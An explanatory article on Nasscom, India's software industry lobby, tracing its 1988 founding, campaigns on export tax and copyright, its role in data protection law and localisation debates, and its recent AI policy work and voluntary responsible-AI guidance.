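# Nasscom: how India's software lobby became a voice on AI policy

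## What is Nasscom, and how did it gain influence?

Nasscom, the National Association of Software and Service Companies, is the main trade association of India's technology industry. Software exporters founded it in 1988 to persuade the government to change rules written for physical goods. It still lobbies for the industry in India and abroad. It also publishes the industry's annual statistics, runs training programmes and takes trade delegations overseas. Over the years it has moved into data protection and artificial intelligence.

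Nasscom is a not-for-profit society funded by the industry, according to its *Annual Report 2018-19*. Any company registered in India that sells IT products or services can join, and the fee depends on the company's revenue. On the scale Nasscom had published by April 2024, a start-up earning less than 20 million rupees a year paid 10,000 rupees, while a company earning more than 100 billion rupees paid 6 million. Nasscom now has more than 3,500 member companies.

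An executive from a member company chairs Nasscom, and a president runs its staff. Srikanth Velamakanni, co-founder and chief executive of the AI and analytics company Fractal, succeeded Sindhu Gangadharan of SAP Labs India as chairperson in April 2026 (Nasscom, 2026). The president is Rajesh Nambiar. Foreign companies are well represented in the leadership. In 2018-19, the executive council included executives from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Intel as well as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys and Wipro. "The Indian industry" in Nasscom's statements therefore includes the Indian arms of American firms.

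Nasscom's latest figures, in *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), put the industry's revenue for the financial year ending in March 2026 at $315 billion, including $246 billion from exports. IT services made up $149 billion and software products only $23 billion. The industry employs about 5.95 million people, according to The Core's *AI Dampens Tech Hiring in India*. These are estimates by the industry's own lobby, and they can be revised substantially. Nasscom raised its total for the previous year from $283 billion to $297 billion, as Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026* noted. That $14 billion revision is nearly as large as the $18 billion of growth Nasscom reported for the latest year.

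### The split from the hardware makers

In the early 1980s, software barely existed as a separate business in India. Ashank Desai, who started the software firm Mastek in 1982, recalls in Fair Observer's *How India's NASSCOM Was Born* that hardware companies supplied software with their machines for very little. Some software entrepreneurs had joined the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology (MAIT), hoping to promote exports. But the hardware firms that dominated MAIT were busy with a growing domestic market and had little reason to care about exports.

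The exporters' grievances were practical. Harish Mehta, then at the computer company Hinditron, describes in a memoir excerpted by Scroll.in how a customs officer insisted on keeping a sample of the software he was exporting, then stapled the floppy disk to a form, destroying it. At a party in Bombay in 1986, where everyone was complaining about the bureaucracy, Mehta proposed an association that would work with the government on its regulations. About thirty people were at the party, and three came to the meeting he called for the next day. He then invited fifteen of the city's most influential software executives, and nearly all came.

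He had a low opinion of MAIT, which he saw as a club of Delhi industrialists who lived off their closeness to politicians. He remembers one hardware chief executive offering to have a troublesome official transferred. But he had led the breakaway, and he was writing decades later. Desai's account is milder. He says the two groups had different markets and opportunities. Around 1987, he says, 30 to 40 software people met in Delhi to decide what to do. MAIT's chairman came and pleaded with them to stay together, but they left anyway. Over the next few months they wrote a constitution and chose a name.

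F.C. Kohli, the head of TCS, by far the largest software firm, hesitated to support the plan. He later told Business India (2001) that he had blessed the project "though I felt bad about it". Harish Mehta says in Management ReThink's *How to be a Catalyst for Your Industry's Ecosystem* that the founders waited for Kohli's agreement because members would have accounted for about 30% of the industry's revenue without TCS and 80% with it. The 80% figure may be too high. *Professional and trade associations in a nascent and formative sector* (Kshetri and Dholakia, 2009) uses Nasscom's own records to put the 38 founding members' share at 65%. Either way, Nasscom could claim to represent most of the industry from its first day.

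### How Nasscom lobbied

From the start, Nasscom's members argued in private until they agreed on one recommendation, and only then went to the government. Harish Mehta cannot remember any member opposing a recommendation afterwards. Officials told him that when other associations made a proposal, some of their members would turn up within 24 hours to disown it. A government department that did not understand software had good reason to prefer a recommendation the whole association supported.

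Multinationals wanted full ownership of back offices in India, which the government did not then allow. Nasscom's members feared that the multinationals would poach their staff and take back work they had been sending to Indian firms. According to Harish Mehta, the members debated the question at length, then recommended full foreign ownership to the finance minister, Manmohan Singh, reasoning that the multinationals would bring better processes and train Indian staff.

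The founders also opened their meetings to any official who dealt with the industry, and they resolved never to pay a bribe for a policy change, which sometimes meant waiting five years for it. N. Vittal, who became the top civil servant at the Department of Electronics in June 1990, was an early beneficiary of the open meetings. In his 2001 tribute, *Dewang Mehta*, Vittal recalls that contacting the industry associations was one of the first things he did in the job.

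Dewang Mehta ran Nasscom from 1991 until his death in April 2001. He was an accountant who had worked with graphics software, and as a child he had watched his father lobby members of parliament for drug companies. "I've never hesitated in calling Nasscom a lobby group," he told Business Today (2001), adding that it was stronger than any other, even the Confederation of Indian Industry. His successor, Kiran Karnik, preferred the phrase "research-based policy intervention", according to Business Standard, and pointed to the industry database that Mehta had started in 1999.

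Much of Nasscom's work was social. It held about six "club" meetings a year in each major city, where company heads, officials, politicians, diplomats and journalists talked over cocktails. It also acted quickly, with staff taking almost 80% of decisions without going to the executive council, according to DQ Week's *Dear Departed*. This doesn't quite fit the founders' memory of patient consensus, but most likely members settled the big demands and left the rest to Dewang Mehta.

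Nasscom then joined government bodies where officials drafted policy. Kshetri and Dholakia list its representatives on committees of the ministries of finance, commerce, labour, external affairs and information technology, among others. Geospatial World's *An Era Ends* records that Dewang Mehta joined the Prime Minister's National IT Task Force in 1998, and domain-b's *India's IT industry loses crusader* (2001) says he also served on the new IT ministry's advisory group and at least three state government bodies. He also helped 19 state governments draft their IT policies, a figure given by both Kshetri and Dholakia and the IT History Society's *Dewang Mehta*. Neither source identifies which provisions were his, and "helped draft" could mean anything from writing the text to commenting on it.

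Abroad, Nasscom focused mainly on the United States, where the industry needed work visas for its engineers and later had to defend outsourcing. Business Today credited Nasscom with "a role" in the rise in H-1B visas, the American permits for skilled foreign workers, between 1996 and 2000, but the claim is weak because Congress sets the limits. Nasscom's lobbying in Washington is better documented for the years after Dewang Mehta's death. In 2003 it publicised a study finding that outsourcing to India had improved American employment, and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton to help make its case to lawmakers. By 2004 it had full-time staff inside the Indian embassy in Washington.

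### Two campaigns: export tax and piracy

The exporters' most valuable demand was a tax exemption for their export profits. Harish Mehta recalls that Vittal offered a one-year exemption in return for $400 million of exports that year, when the industry was selling perhaps $150 million. The founders went back and told him that they wanted the exemption but could manage only $200 million, and would not promise what they could not deliver. Harish Mehta says this honesty won Vittal's trust.

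The government waived the tax in late 1990, and Manmohan Singh extended the waiver indefinitely in his 1991 budget speech, according to *From Produce and Protect to Promoting Private Industry* (Mistree, 2018), a history of the industry by a political scientist at Stanford Law School. Dewang Mehta had collected endorsements for the waiver from 40 members of parliament, according to Business India. It is hard to know how much they mattered, because India was close to running out of foreign currency and an industry that earned dollars already had a strong case. Mistree, however, finds it odd that a government so short of money gave up the revenue. The issue came back in 2000, when the budget proposed a tax on profits. Business Today called the fight that followed perhaps the most significant display of Nasscom's lobbying power, and Kshetri and Dholakia count the government's favourable response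 on profits tax among the wishes it granted the industry. Nasscom's requests for the 2027-28 budget include more certainty on the tax treatment of foreign specialists working in India, according to *Tech industry seeks AI transformation fund, tax reforms in Budget 2027-28* (IANS, 2026).

Nasscom wanted a stronger copyright law to curb software piracy, as did foreign publishers, including some much larger companies. Officials were suspicious at first because they thought such a law would benefit only foreign software companies. By his own account, in a 1999 interview that Kshetri and Dholakia quote, Dewang Mehta won them over by arguing that this might be true to begin with, but that protection would in time encourage Indians to create intellectual property of their own. Parliament amended the Copyright Act in 1994, and the changes took effect on 10 May 1995. Nasscom also joined its old rival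 MAIT in setting up a federation against software theft.

### Who deserves the credit?

Kshetri and Dholakia give Nasscom much of the credit for the industry's success. They argue that governments in developing countries often lack the money, expertise and political freedom to create rules for a new industry. They cite Chandrababu Naidu, the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, who championed the IT industry, was accused of neglecting farmers and the poor, and lost office in 2004. An association can do similar work away from voters' attention. It can set standards for members and expel those who ignore them, as Nasscom later tried to do on data security. It can also lend its expertise to the state. They contrast Nasscom with its Chinese counterpart, which had much less freedom to act and brought about much less change.

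The argument is plausible, but the evidence is rather thin. Kshetri and Dholakia studied only Nasscom, which they chose partly because they considered it a model of best practice, and they relied heavily on press coverage and Dewang Mehta's interviews. Many of the successes they list were also government decisions on tax, copyright and infrastructure, which fits poorly with the idea that the association stood in for a government that could not act.

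Mistree starts the story earlier. In late 1984, less than a month after Rajiv Gandhi became prime minister, his government announced a computer policy that recognised software as an industry, which let firms borrow from banks and claim exemptions from duty. A 1986 policy allowed exporters to import computers duty-free if they earned two and a half times the machine's cost within four years. Officials also let Citibank and Texas Instruments run private satellite links to their Indian offices, and one official boasted of breaking 26 rules for Texas Instruments. All of this happened before Nasscom existed, but in Mistree's account the lobby had a large say in what followed. By the end of the 1980s generalist civil servants had replaced the reformers at the Department of Electronics, and they took their cues from the industry, which turned the department into what he calls an "almost unwitting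 handmaiden".

The export figures in Mistree's paper tend to support his view. Software exports grew by about 47% a year between 1980 and 1985, from a tiny base, by 31% a year over the rest of the decade, and by 35% a year in the first half of the 1990s. Growth did not jump when Nasscom was founded. The fastest growth, about 53% a year, came in the late 1990s, when companies abroad were paying Indian firms to prepare their systems for the year 2000 and the euro. The figures are too coarse to rule out that exports would have grown more slowly without the tax waiver, but they make it hard to credit Nasscom with most of the boom.

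Another doubt is whether Nasscom's victories were good for anyone else. Athreye and Chaturvedi (2007) compare the software and biotechnology associations in *Industry Associations and Technology-based Growth in India*. They point out that such bodies often make up for a poor business environment, but that rent-seeking compromises their standing as sources of growth. Rent-seeking means using political influence to gain income, for example through a tax break or protection from competitors, without producing more in return. Dewang Mehta said Nasscom never lobbied for anything that was good for the industry but bad for the country.

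Of the policies Nasscom backed, the export tax waiver looks most like a rent, since other taxpayers bore the cost and profitable exporters kept the money, though it may have paid for itself in foreign currency and jobs. Nasscom's support for foreign-owned back offices looks less like rent-seeking, because it invited competitors in. So does its campaign against import duty on software, which fell from 114% in 1992 to zero in 1997. But the industry never had a single interest. Cutting the duty helped exporters who used foreign software as a tool, while removing protection from Indian firms trying to sell their own packages at home.

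### The product firms form their own body

In 2013 thirty software product companies set up their own think-tank, the Indian Software Product Industry Round Table, or iSPIRT. Bharat Goenka, co-founder of the accounting software company Tally Solutions, complained that product companies had less influence in Nasscom than services companies, and that its policy work favoured services. Another founder, Sharad Sharma, wanted "a louder voice in policy making". Knowledge at Wharton (2013) reported these remarks and Nasscom's reply. The complaint closely resembled the one the software exporters had made about MAIT a quarter of a century earlier.

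Product firms evidently did not feel they had an equal voice in Nasscom, and their view had some basis. Nasscom's past chairmen up to 2018 include three from TCS and two from Cognizant, both large services companies, and the biggest services firms pay the highest fees. Harish Mehta maintains that small and large members, and product and services firms, have an equal voice.

N. Chandrasekaran, Nasscom's chairman and the chief executive of TCS, played the matter down. He said that a growing body could not do everything it wanted to, and that he saw no conflict with iSPIRT. But in July 2012 Nasscom had already asked a committee under N.R. Narayana Murthy, a co-founder of Infosys, to review its direction, and the committee came close to conceding the point. Murthy said that Nasscom had concentrated since its founding on IT services, outsourcing, engineering services and foreign companies' in-house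 centres. His committee wanted more attention to software products, internet and mobile businesses and the domestic market, and a new executive council that would represent them properly. By 2018-19 the heads of Nasscom's product, small-business and internet councils had seats on the executive council. The chairman that year came from Wipro, and the vice-chairman from the outsourcing company WNS.

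## Why did a software lobby take up data protection and cybersecurity?

Nasscom took up data protection because its outsourcing members could lose business without it. In business process outsourcing (BPO), a company pays another firm, often abroad, to run work such as call centres or claims handling, and usually has to hand over its customers' details. In the mid-2000s British journalists reported that those details were leaking out of India. A seller offered a reporter from Channel 4's *Dispatches* hundreds of thousands of banking and financial profiles, and The Sun also investigated, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In 2005 police in Pune caught data thieves from MphasiS, a large outsourcing company.

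Indian law offered little reassurance. The privacy standards in the Information Technology Act of 2000 did not apply to businesses, as Kshetri and Dholakia note, and by 2006 nobody accused of data fraud had been convicted. Indian call centres may have been no worse than others. Kshetri and Dholakia cite studies by the research firm Forrester and Britain's Banking Code Standards Board that rated the call centres' standards among the best in the world.

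But foreign clients could not easily tell a careful firm from a careless one. Nandkumar Saravade, a police officer who had become Nasscom's director of cyber security, worked on the problem with Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, a doctoral student. In *A Self-Regulatory Initiative in Data Security and Privacy Protection*, they wrote that smaller companies lacked staff to handle security and that one breach could tarnish the whole industry. Even a firm with excellent security therefore had a reason to want its competitors to improve.

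### Police training, background checks and a watchdog

Nasscom began working with the Mumbai police in 2003. It helped the Mumbai and Thane forces set up a cybercrime unit and train officers to investigate data theft. In 2005 it announced training for the Pune unit that had handled the MphasiS case. It also held meetings to educate lawyers and asked the government for a special court to try computer crimes. The lack of convictions by 2006 suggests these efforts had not yet achieved much, though three years is not long for a criminal case in India.

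In January 2006, Nasscom launched the National Skills Registry, a database run by a third party. Call-centre workers entered their details, and employers used it to check the backgrounds of current and prospective staff. In principle, a worker sacked for stealing data would struggle to get a job at another call centre. But registration was voluntary, and the checks were useful only if most workers signed up. Kshetri and Dholakia say the registry made background checks easier, cheaper and more accurate, but the article they cite for this dates from 2005, before the registry opened.

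Nasscom's most ambitious answer was the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), which it announced in April 2007 and formed in 2008. IT World Canada's *India's IT industry to set up data security watchdog* described the plan in 2006 as an independent body that would set standards, train companies to meet them and discipline those that did not. Nasscom budgeted $300,000 for the first year, after which DSCI was supposed to fund itself through membership, training and audit fees.

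In theory, DSCI could punish or expel a member that broke its standards, though expulsion would hurt a firm only if its clients cared about membership. It could also report a firm to the police, but Pinsent Masons pointed out that anyone could do that. DSCI had no legal powers, so it could not impose a statutory fine or order a firm to compensate a customer. It also could not act against companies that never joined, a weakness that Saravade and Kumaraguru admitted.

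American business was also involved in the design. In *Trusted Information Management*, Cooney (2007) advised Nasscom on behalf of companies affiliated with the US-India Business Council. She wanted DSCI to monitor its members and refer some cases to the government. But she suggested it start by admitting firms that had privacy and security procedures, without holding them to a specific code of conduct, because this would take fewer resources.

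There is no available evidence that DSCI ever expelled anyone. In November 2017 Nasscom and DSCI described DSCI's work in some detail in a joint submission to the telecom regulator. More than 500 people from over 150 organisations held its privacy qualifications, but only a "couple" of organisations had been assessed for its privacy certificate. The submission mentions no firm that DSCI had punished or expelled. DSCI may have expelled firms quietly, but that would have done little to reassure a British bank. DSCI's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) calls it an industry body and think tank that works through advocacy, training and outreach, a different role from the watchdog Nasscom first had in mind.

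### A British bank's files in Bengaluru

Nasscom also wanted better laws. It worked with the IT ministry on data protection drafts meant to match European and American standards, and it recommended changes to the Information Technology Act. A 2008 amendment added section 43A, which made companies liable for failing to take reasonable security measures. On 11 April 2011, the government issued detailed rules under that section for sensitive data such as passwords and financial details.

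As first published, the Section 43A rules seemed to require a Bengaluru call centre handling a British bank's customer files to get each customer's written consent first. The call centre would also have had to let customers see and correct their data, and to appoint a grievance officer to deal with complaints within a month, under the text published by itlaw.in. But the customers had given their details to the bank, not the call centre. Outsourcing firms feared they could not comply, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Outsourcers Exempt from India's Privacy Regulations* (2011).

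The government gave way on 24 August 2011. It clarified that a company handling data under contract with another company, in India or abroad, is not subject to rules 5 and 6, which contain the duties on consent, access, correction, complaints and disclosure (Press Information Bureau, 2011). The call centre in Bengaluru still needed a privacy policy and reasonable security practices, and still had to honour its contract with the bank, which remained subject to British law. The bank's customers therefore kept their rights in Britain. In India, they could seek compensation if poor security harmed them but could not demand to see their files.

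Nasscom probably contributed to this, but the documents do not prove it. Ananthapur, writing in the law journal *SCRIPTed*, says only that the government was addressing the outsourcing industry's concerns. IFSEC Global reported that Nasscom and DSCI welcomed the clarification and blamed the confusion on how some law firms had read the rules. Yet in a May statement, reposted by Civil Service Times (2011), the government had defended the same rules by saying that the "Industry Association", which it did not name, had endorsed them. If the association was Nasscom, it had either missed the problem or assumed that nobody would read the rules so literally.

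The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (the DPDP Act), India's first general data protection law, goes further. Section 17(1)(d) applies when a firm in India processes the data of people outside the country under a contract with someone abroad. It exempts the bank's files from the Act's duties on consent and breach reporting, from the customers' rights to access and correct their data, and from the restrictions on sending data out of India.

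Two duties still apply, according to the text in Indian Kanoon's *Section 17 in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023). Section 8(1) concerns responsibility for complying with the Act, and section 8(5) requires reasonable security safeguards. Both fall on the "data fiduciary", the Act's term for whoever decides the purpose and means of the processing. In this case, the bank is the data fiduciary, so the call centre could argue that even these duties bind it only through its contract.

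The exemption takes effect on 13 May 2027, according to DPDP Wiki's *Section 17* (2023). Until then, the 2011 rules and the clarification still apply.

### How the exemption got into the Act

The exemption goes back to a committee that the government set up in 2017 to draft a data protection law. B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, chaired it, and its members included Rama Vedashree, DSCI's chief executive and a former Nasscom vice president. In its July 2018 report, the committee suggested that the law could let the government exempt companies that process only the data of foreigners outside India, according to Scroll.in's *Justice Srikrishna committee submits report on data protection to Centre*. The aim was to spare those companies from complying with two sets of rules, as Majmudar & Partners' *India's proposed data privacy law* explains.

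Nasscom wanted more than a government power to exempt outsourcers, since the government might not use it. When a revised bill appeared in 2019 with the power largely unchanged, Nasscom-DSCI replied that the industry needed "greater certainty". In July 2020 they asked the parliamentary committee studying the bill to write the exemption into the text itself, according to Nasscom (2020). The 2023 Act includes the exemption in its text.

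What Nasscom got was unusually close to what it asked for. But the Srikrishna report already contained the idea of an exemption, and it is unclear how much of that was Vedashree's doing. Foreign banks also had an interest in the exemption. ASIFMA (2018), a lobby for Asia's securities industry, stressed India's strength as an outsourcing location in its response to the draft. The government could also grant the exemption easily, because the people who lost Indian privacy rights were not Indian voters.

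### The fight over data localisation

The Srikrishna committee's draft also required companies to keep a copy of all personal data in India, a form of data localisation, which means requiring data to be stored or processed inside the country. Vedashree dissented in a note attached to the committee's report. She called the restrictions on sending data abroad "not only regressive, but against the fundamental tenets of our liberal economy", as quoted in ThePrint's *Data protection panel 'may have' been a divided house, decision is collective*. According to HuffPost India's *Srikrishna Report* (2018), she also warned that localisation could become a trade barrier. She objected to classifying passwords and financial data as sensitive because she thought the committee's criteria could cover any type of data.

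Nasscom had already given the telecom regulator a more commercial reason in 2017, warning that Indian outsourcing companies would have much less data to process if other countries copied India and kept their data at home. When the draft came out, Nasscom's *Updated Summary* (2018) repeated the warning about trade barriers and added that Indian start-ups might not be able to use global cloud services.

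Srikrishna was unmoved, telling ThePrint that "vested interest always tries to protect its turf". This was fair to say of Nasscom, but people without its interests had reached the same conclusion. Rishikesha Krishnan, a management professor on the committee, dissented too, arguing that storing a copy in India would add costs without a proportional benefit to data protection. Amba Kak, Mozilla's policy adviser in India, counted the requirement among the bill's loopholes.

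The government then retreated in stages. The 2019 bill dropped the requirement to keep a local copy of ordinary personal data. Sensitive data still had to be stored in India, and that category still included financial data but no longer included passwords. Under the DPDP Act, companies may send personal data to any country that the government has not restricted, and it had restricted none when *Doing Business In...* (Ramachandran, Jain and colleagues, 2026) described the law. Industry regulators can still require local storage.

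Nasscom cannot take sole credit for this. American financial companies also campaigned against localisation, as did BSA, an American-led software lobby whose members include Apple and Microsoft. After the Act passed, draft rules in January 2025 brought localisation back through a government committee, which Nasscom (2025) called a "novel provision". By March, Nasscom was asking the government to reconsider, arguing that the curbs seemed inconsistent with the Act, according to *Nasscom flags concerns over data localisation* (Kannan, 2025).

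### Who should police the industry?

While the European Union was still debating its current data protection law, DSCI proposed in *Strengthening Privacy Protection through Co-Regulation* that Indian industry bodies write and enforce privacy codes with legal recognition from the government. DSCI argued that no single authority could enforce the law across every industry in such a vast country, and that industry bodies knew their own sectors better. It wanted "light weight" regulation and no data protection authority. It also noted that Canada, Australia and Japan had all developed industry codes before they passed privacy laws.

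DSCI also had Indian precedents for co-regulation. Under the 2011 rules, a company could meet its security duties by following an industry association's code, provided that the government had approved the code and an independent auditor checked the company regularly. A government-appointed committee under Justice A.P. Shah had also recommended co-regulation, but it wanted privacy commissioners to be the main enforcers and to supervise the industry bodies, while DSCI was asking for industry bodies without commissioners. DSCI conceded that enforcement by business associations is generally "not very strict", and deferred discussion of how they should penalise companies.

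DSCI depends on fees from the companies it is supposed to discipline, so its independence is an obvious worry. In her comments on the 2018 bill, Kak questioned whether even the proposed state regulator would be independent enough when it ruled on cases. She was not talking about DSCI, but her objection applies more strongly to a body funded this way.

Nasscom and DSCI later moved towards accepting a regulator. In their 2017 submission they complained that, unlike European regulators, Indian officials could not open a privacy case on their own initiative or impose fines. They welcomed the data protection authority in the 2018 draft, and in 2020 they asked that it be independent and required by law to consult industry. But they still favoured letting companies certify their own compliance, with outside audits as a check, and wanted contracts to govern the duties of firms that process data for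 others.

Nasscom mostly wanted a law strict enough to reassure foreign clients but light on its own members. It also made some demands that would have protected ordinary Indians. In its 2017 submission, for example, it called for judicial oversight of surveillance and said that police should not ask companies for bulk data.

The two aims also conflicted. The submission suggested lobbying for India to be recognised as having an "adequate level of protection", which makes it easier for European companies to send personal data there. But the exemption for foreigners' data probably rules that out, according to Clifford Chance's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act* (2023). Nasscom pressed for the exemption anyway. Its members already had contracts that their foreign clients accepted, while European recognition would probably have required India to give those clients' customers rights against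 the outsourcing companies themselves.

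## Why did Nasscom turn to AI, and what did it build?

Nasscom took up AI in about 2018, at first as a new source of business for its members. AI has since become a threat to them too, because Indian IT firms have long charged mainly for their staff's time, and AI lets them do the same work in fewer hours. By November 2026 Nasscom was asking the government to help pay for the change.

Debjani Ghosh became Nasscom's president in April 2018. In Nasscom's annual report for 2018-19, her priorities for 2019 included making India a centre of innovation in AI, internet-connected devices and cybersecurity. She also wanted Nasscom to take the lead in developing regulation that balanced innovation with security. Her flagship project was FutureSkills, a training platform on which more than 200,000 employees had registered, and AI was not yet the main theme.

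The government had started earlier, setting up an AI task force in 2017. MeitY also formed its own AI committees. In June 2018 NITI Aayog, the government's policy think-tank, published a national AI strategy. The strategy called for clear mechanisms to make sure people used AI responsibly, according to CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras.

Nasscom's contribution to this is unclear. Ghosh had been president for only about two months when the strategy came out, and she set her priorities for 2019 after that, so Nasscom may have been following the government's lead. Nasscom was not the obvious outside partner later either. When NITI Aayog worked out how to put responsible AI principles into practice, *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021) named the World Economic Forum as "Knowledge partner", though NITI Aayog may still have consulted Nasscom.

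### Projects with the government

Nasscom's role is better documented in the projects it runs with the government. It has a Centre of Excellence for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence with the state of Karnataka. According to Nasscom's *What We Do*, the centre is meant to speed up innovation and help organisations find uses for the technology. MeitY leads a separate Nasscom centre for internet-connected devices, and that centre has since added AI to its name.

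INDIAai is a national website about AI that Nasscom set up with MeitY and the National e-Governance Division, a government body that works on digital services. Nasscom called it "the National AI Portal of India" on an older page. INDIAai published a report on generative AI in 2023, about a week before Nasscom issued its own guidelines on the subject (MediaNama, *NASSCOM issues guidelines on research, development and use of Generative AI*, 2023). The site also hosts Nasscom's guidance on responsible AI, so a company looking for government advice could easily end up reading industry advice instead.

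That is useful for a lobby, but neither the Karnataka centre nor INDIAai makes rules. Nasscom mostly describes their purpose and gives little evidence of what they have achieved.

### Selling fewer hours

Suppose an American insurer pays an Indian firm by the hour for 100 engineers to maintain its software. If AI tools let 70 engineers do the same job, the insurer will expect a bill about 30% smaller. If the insurer instead pays a fixed price for working software, the Indian firm can keep some of the saving. But the firm has to spend money on tools and training first, and it bears the extra cost if the job takes longer than expected.

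Srikanth Velamakanni, Nasscom's chairperson, called slower hiring "the elephant in the room" in The Mainstream's *AI to boost India's tech growth and hiring outlook despite short-term slowdown*. He blamed it partly on weak growth and partly on AI that makes it easier to do the same work with fewer human hours. TCS plans to hire around 25,000 new graduates in the 2027 financial year, down from 44,000 the year before. AI does not yet bring in much money to compensate. Nasscom estimates India's AI revenue at $10–12 billion (Padmanabhan, 2026, *AI is now the 'foundational operating system'*), or 3–4% of the technology industry's total revenue.

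The government accepts this diagnosis. NITI Aayog's *India's Technology Services* (2026), a roadmap published in February, puts the industry's growth at 4–5% a year, down from 11–13% during the pandemic boom. On its current path, the industry would miss the government's 2035 revenue goal of $750–850 billion by $250–300 billion. The roadmap recommends that firms move from charging for hours to charging for results.

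This is not really independent confirmation, though. Many of the figures came from Nasscom. Sangeeta Gupta, a senior vice president at Nasscom, sat on the nine-member expert council, along with the heads of several IT companies. Ghosh, by then a fellow at NITI Aayog, wrote one of the forewords.

Nasscom has also described the threat differently to different audiences. On 17 February 2026 its head of AI, Ankit Bose, said publicly that AI would not hurt Indian companies' business and would transform jobs rather than cut them, according to Rediff's *AI provides huge opportunities to Indian firms; won't hurt business* (2026). In November, when it was seeking money from the government, Nasscom said that AI was "fundamentally reshaping global technology demand, business models and the nature of employment". Both statements can be true, since firms may have to spend heavily before they profit from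 AI.

### The request for public money

The November statement came with Nasscom's requests for the 2027-28 budget. The main one was a three-year AI Services Transformation and Innovation Scheme, which MeitY and the finance ministry would design in consultation with the industry. According to Free Press Journal's *Nasscom Proposes 3-Year Government-Backed AI Scheme To Accelerate India's Tech Industry Growth*, it would help companies develop and sell AI products and services built and run from India, including products that clients pay for by subscription, by use or by results.

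The scheme would also support retraining. Nasscom wants to combine courses with supervised work on real projects, so that existing staff can move into new roles and new recruits get practical experience. For smaller companies, it suggested shared technical facilities, help from specialists and joint projects.

Small firms have a reasonable case for help. They find it harder to borrow, and they cannot easily release staff for training while those staff are working for clients. A firm that pays for training may also lose the worker to a competitor, so companies may train fewer people than the industry needs. The case is much weaker for a company as large as TCS, which can afford to retrain its staff and would have to do so anyway to keep its clients. If most of the money went to firms like that, taxpayers would be paying for training that would have happened without their money.

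Several of Nasscom's requests resemble NITI Aayog's advice in the February roadmap, which included support for research and development, a national AI training programme, and clearer rules on employee share options. Nasscom now wants employees of unlisted companies to pay tax on their options only when they sell the shares, when the company lists, or ten years after they exercise the options, whichever comes first. It is asking the government to act partly on advice that it helped to prepare, which shows good access to officials. The government has not yet agreed to the scheme.

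### Voluntary guidance on responsible AI

Nasscom has also published guidance on responsible AI, meaning practices intended to make AI systems fair, safe, transparent and accountable. Its first guidance was a Responsible AI Resource Kit, apparently released in 2022. By June 2023, Nasscom was planning to improve the kit, according to Communications Today. Nasscom's Responsible AI Hub now produces this guidance.

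The guidelines on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, followed in early June 2023. MediaNama dates them to 5 June, while the law firm Fox Mandal's *NASSCOM Unveils Guidelines For Generative AI* gives 6 June. Under the guidelines, researchers should follow privacy rules and tell the public certain things about their projects. Developers should assess risks and keep internal oversight throughout a product's life, respect data protection and intellectual property rules, and consider human and environmental well-being. They should also disclose the sources of their data and algorithms, and other non-proprietary technical information. Users should obey the terms of service, respect other people's rights and avoid spreading disinformation.

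Many of these duties restate existing law or the contract a user has already accepted. The disclosure duty goes further, but a developer can presumably decide for itself what counts as proprietary.

Nobody appears to check whether companies follow the guidelines. MediaNama wondered how companies would implement them, "if at all". Nasscom planned to raise awareness and write more specific guidance for different uses. Anivar Aravind, a public interest technologist in Bengaluru, told Frontline that it was good for the industry to build its own principles. But he wanted more attention to how companies released their products, because India's limited datasets made bias more likely.

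The next publication, *The Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India* (Shekhar and Mithal, 2024), was more practical. It set out risks at each stage of building an AI system and suggested ways to reduce them. Raj Shekhar worked for Nasscom and Vibhav Mithal for the law firm Anand and Anand. Nasscom launched the playbook in New Delhi on 29 November 2024 (Nasscom, 2024).

For example, a developer planning a model that predicts or classifies things should write down its purpose, identify whom it could help or harm, and decide in advance how to measure its errors. The developer should also check that the model suits the languages, culture and laws of the places where people will use it. This sensible advice could save a small company without an ethics team a lot of time.

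On harder questions, Shekhar and Mithal leave companies a way out. They say a developer should erase personal data when someone withdraws consent for its use, unless another law requires keeping it. If erasure is technically infeasible, the developer should "register your constraints" for internal assessors or outside auditors. This could easily happen with AI, because removing one person's data from a trained model is difficult. But recording the problem does not amount to complying with the DPDP Act, and it does little for the person who wanted their data removed.

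The preface also warns against reading any of the suggestions rigidly, or using the playbook to decide who is responsible when several companies build a system together. The people who gave feedback included staff from TCS, Infosys, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and a few people from civil society groups and universities.

Nasscom got the government's approval for this approach. Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official who also ran the government's IndiaAI Mission, wrote the playbook's foreword and called voluntary adherence to responsible AI principles "critical". The foreword gave the playbook some official standing but did not make it legally binding.

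DSCI, Nasscom's earlier experiment with self-regulation, was supposed to discipline its members, but Nasscom does not seem to have planned any penalty for companies that ignore its AI guidance. Amlan Mohanty, a lawyer who used to lead Google's public policy work in India, interviewed more than a dozen experts for a 2025 paper on AI self-regulation. He found broad support for self-regulation in government and industry, but civil society groups thought it was self-serving and unlikely to change harmful behaviour without binding rules as well.

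Mohanty favours self-regulation, and he discloses that he advises organisations that could benefit from his findings. But he thinks self-regulation is unlikely to work without incentives. He suggests, for example, that the government could require companies to adopt voluntary commitments before they bid for public contracts. That might well have more effect than another handbook, since many companies want government work, though it would make the commitments less voluntary.

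### What executives say about their own companies

Nasscom's main evidence that companies are taking responsible AI seriously is its own survey of 574 senior executives at companies that develop or use AI in India, conducted in October and November 2025. About 30% reported mature responsible AI practices, and another 45% said they were putting formal frameworks in place.

Nasscom also found that nearly 60% of the businesses confident of expanding their use of AI responsibly had mature practices, as The Tribune reported. NewKerala's headline, *60% of Indian Firms Confident in Scaling AI Responsibly, Says Nasscom* (2026), wrongly presents this figure as the share of all businesses that were confident.

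Nasscom presented the results as steady progress since its previous survey, Nasscom's *The State of Responsible AI in India 2023* (2023). But the share of businesses reporting mature practices had barely changed, and it had fallen in several groups:

| Businesses reporting mature practices | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses | 29% | about 30% |
| Large companies | 43% | 46% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 28% | 20% |
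| Start-ups | 19% | 16% |
| Banking, finance and insurance | 38% | 35% |
| Technology, media and telecoms | 30% | 31% |
| Healthcare | 21% | 18% |

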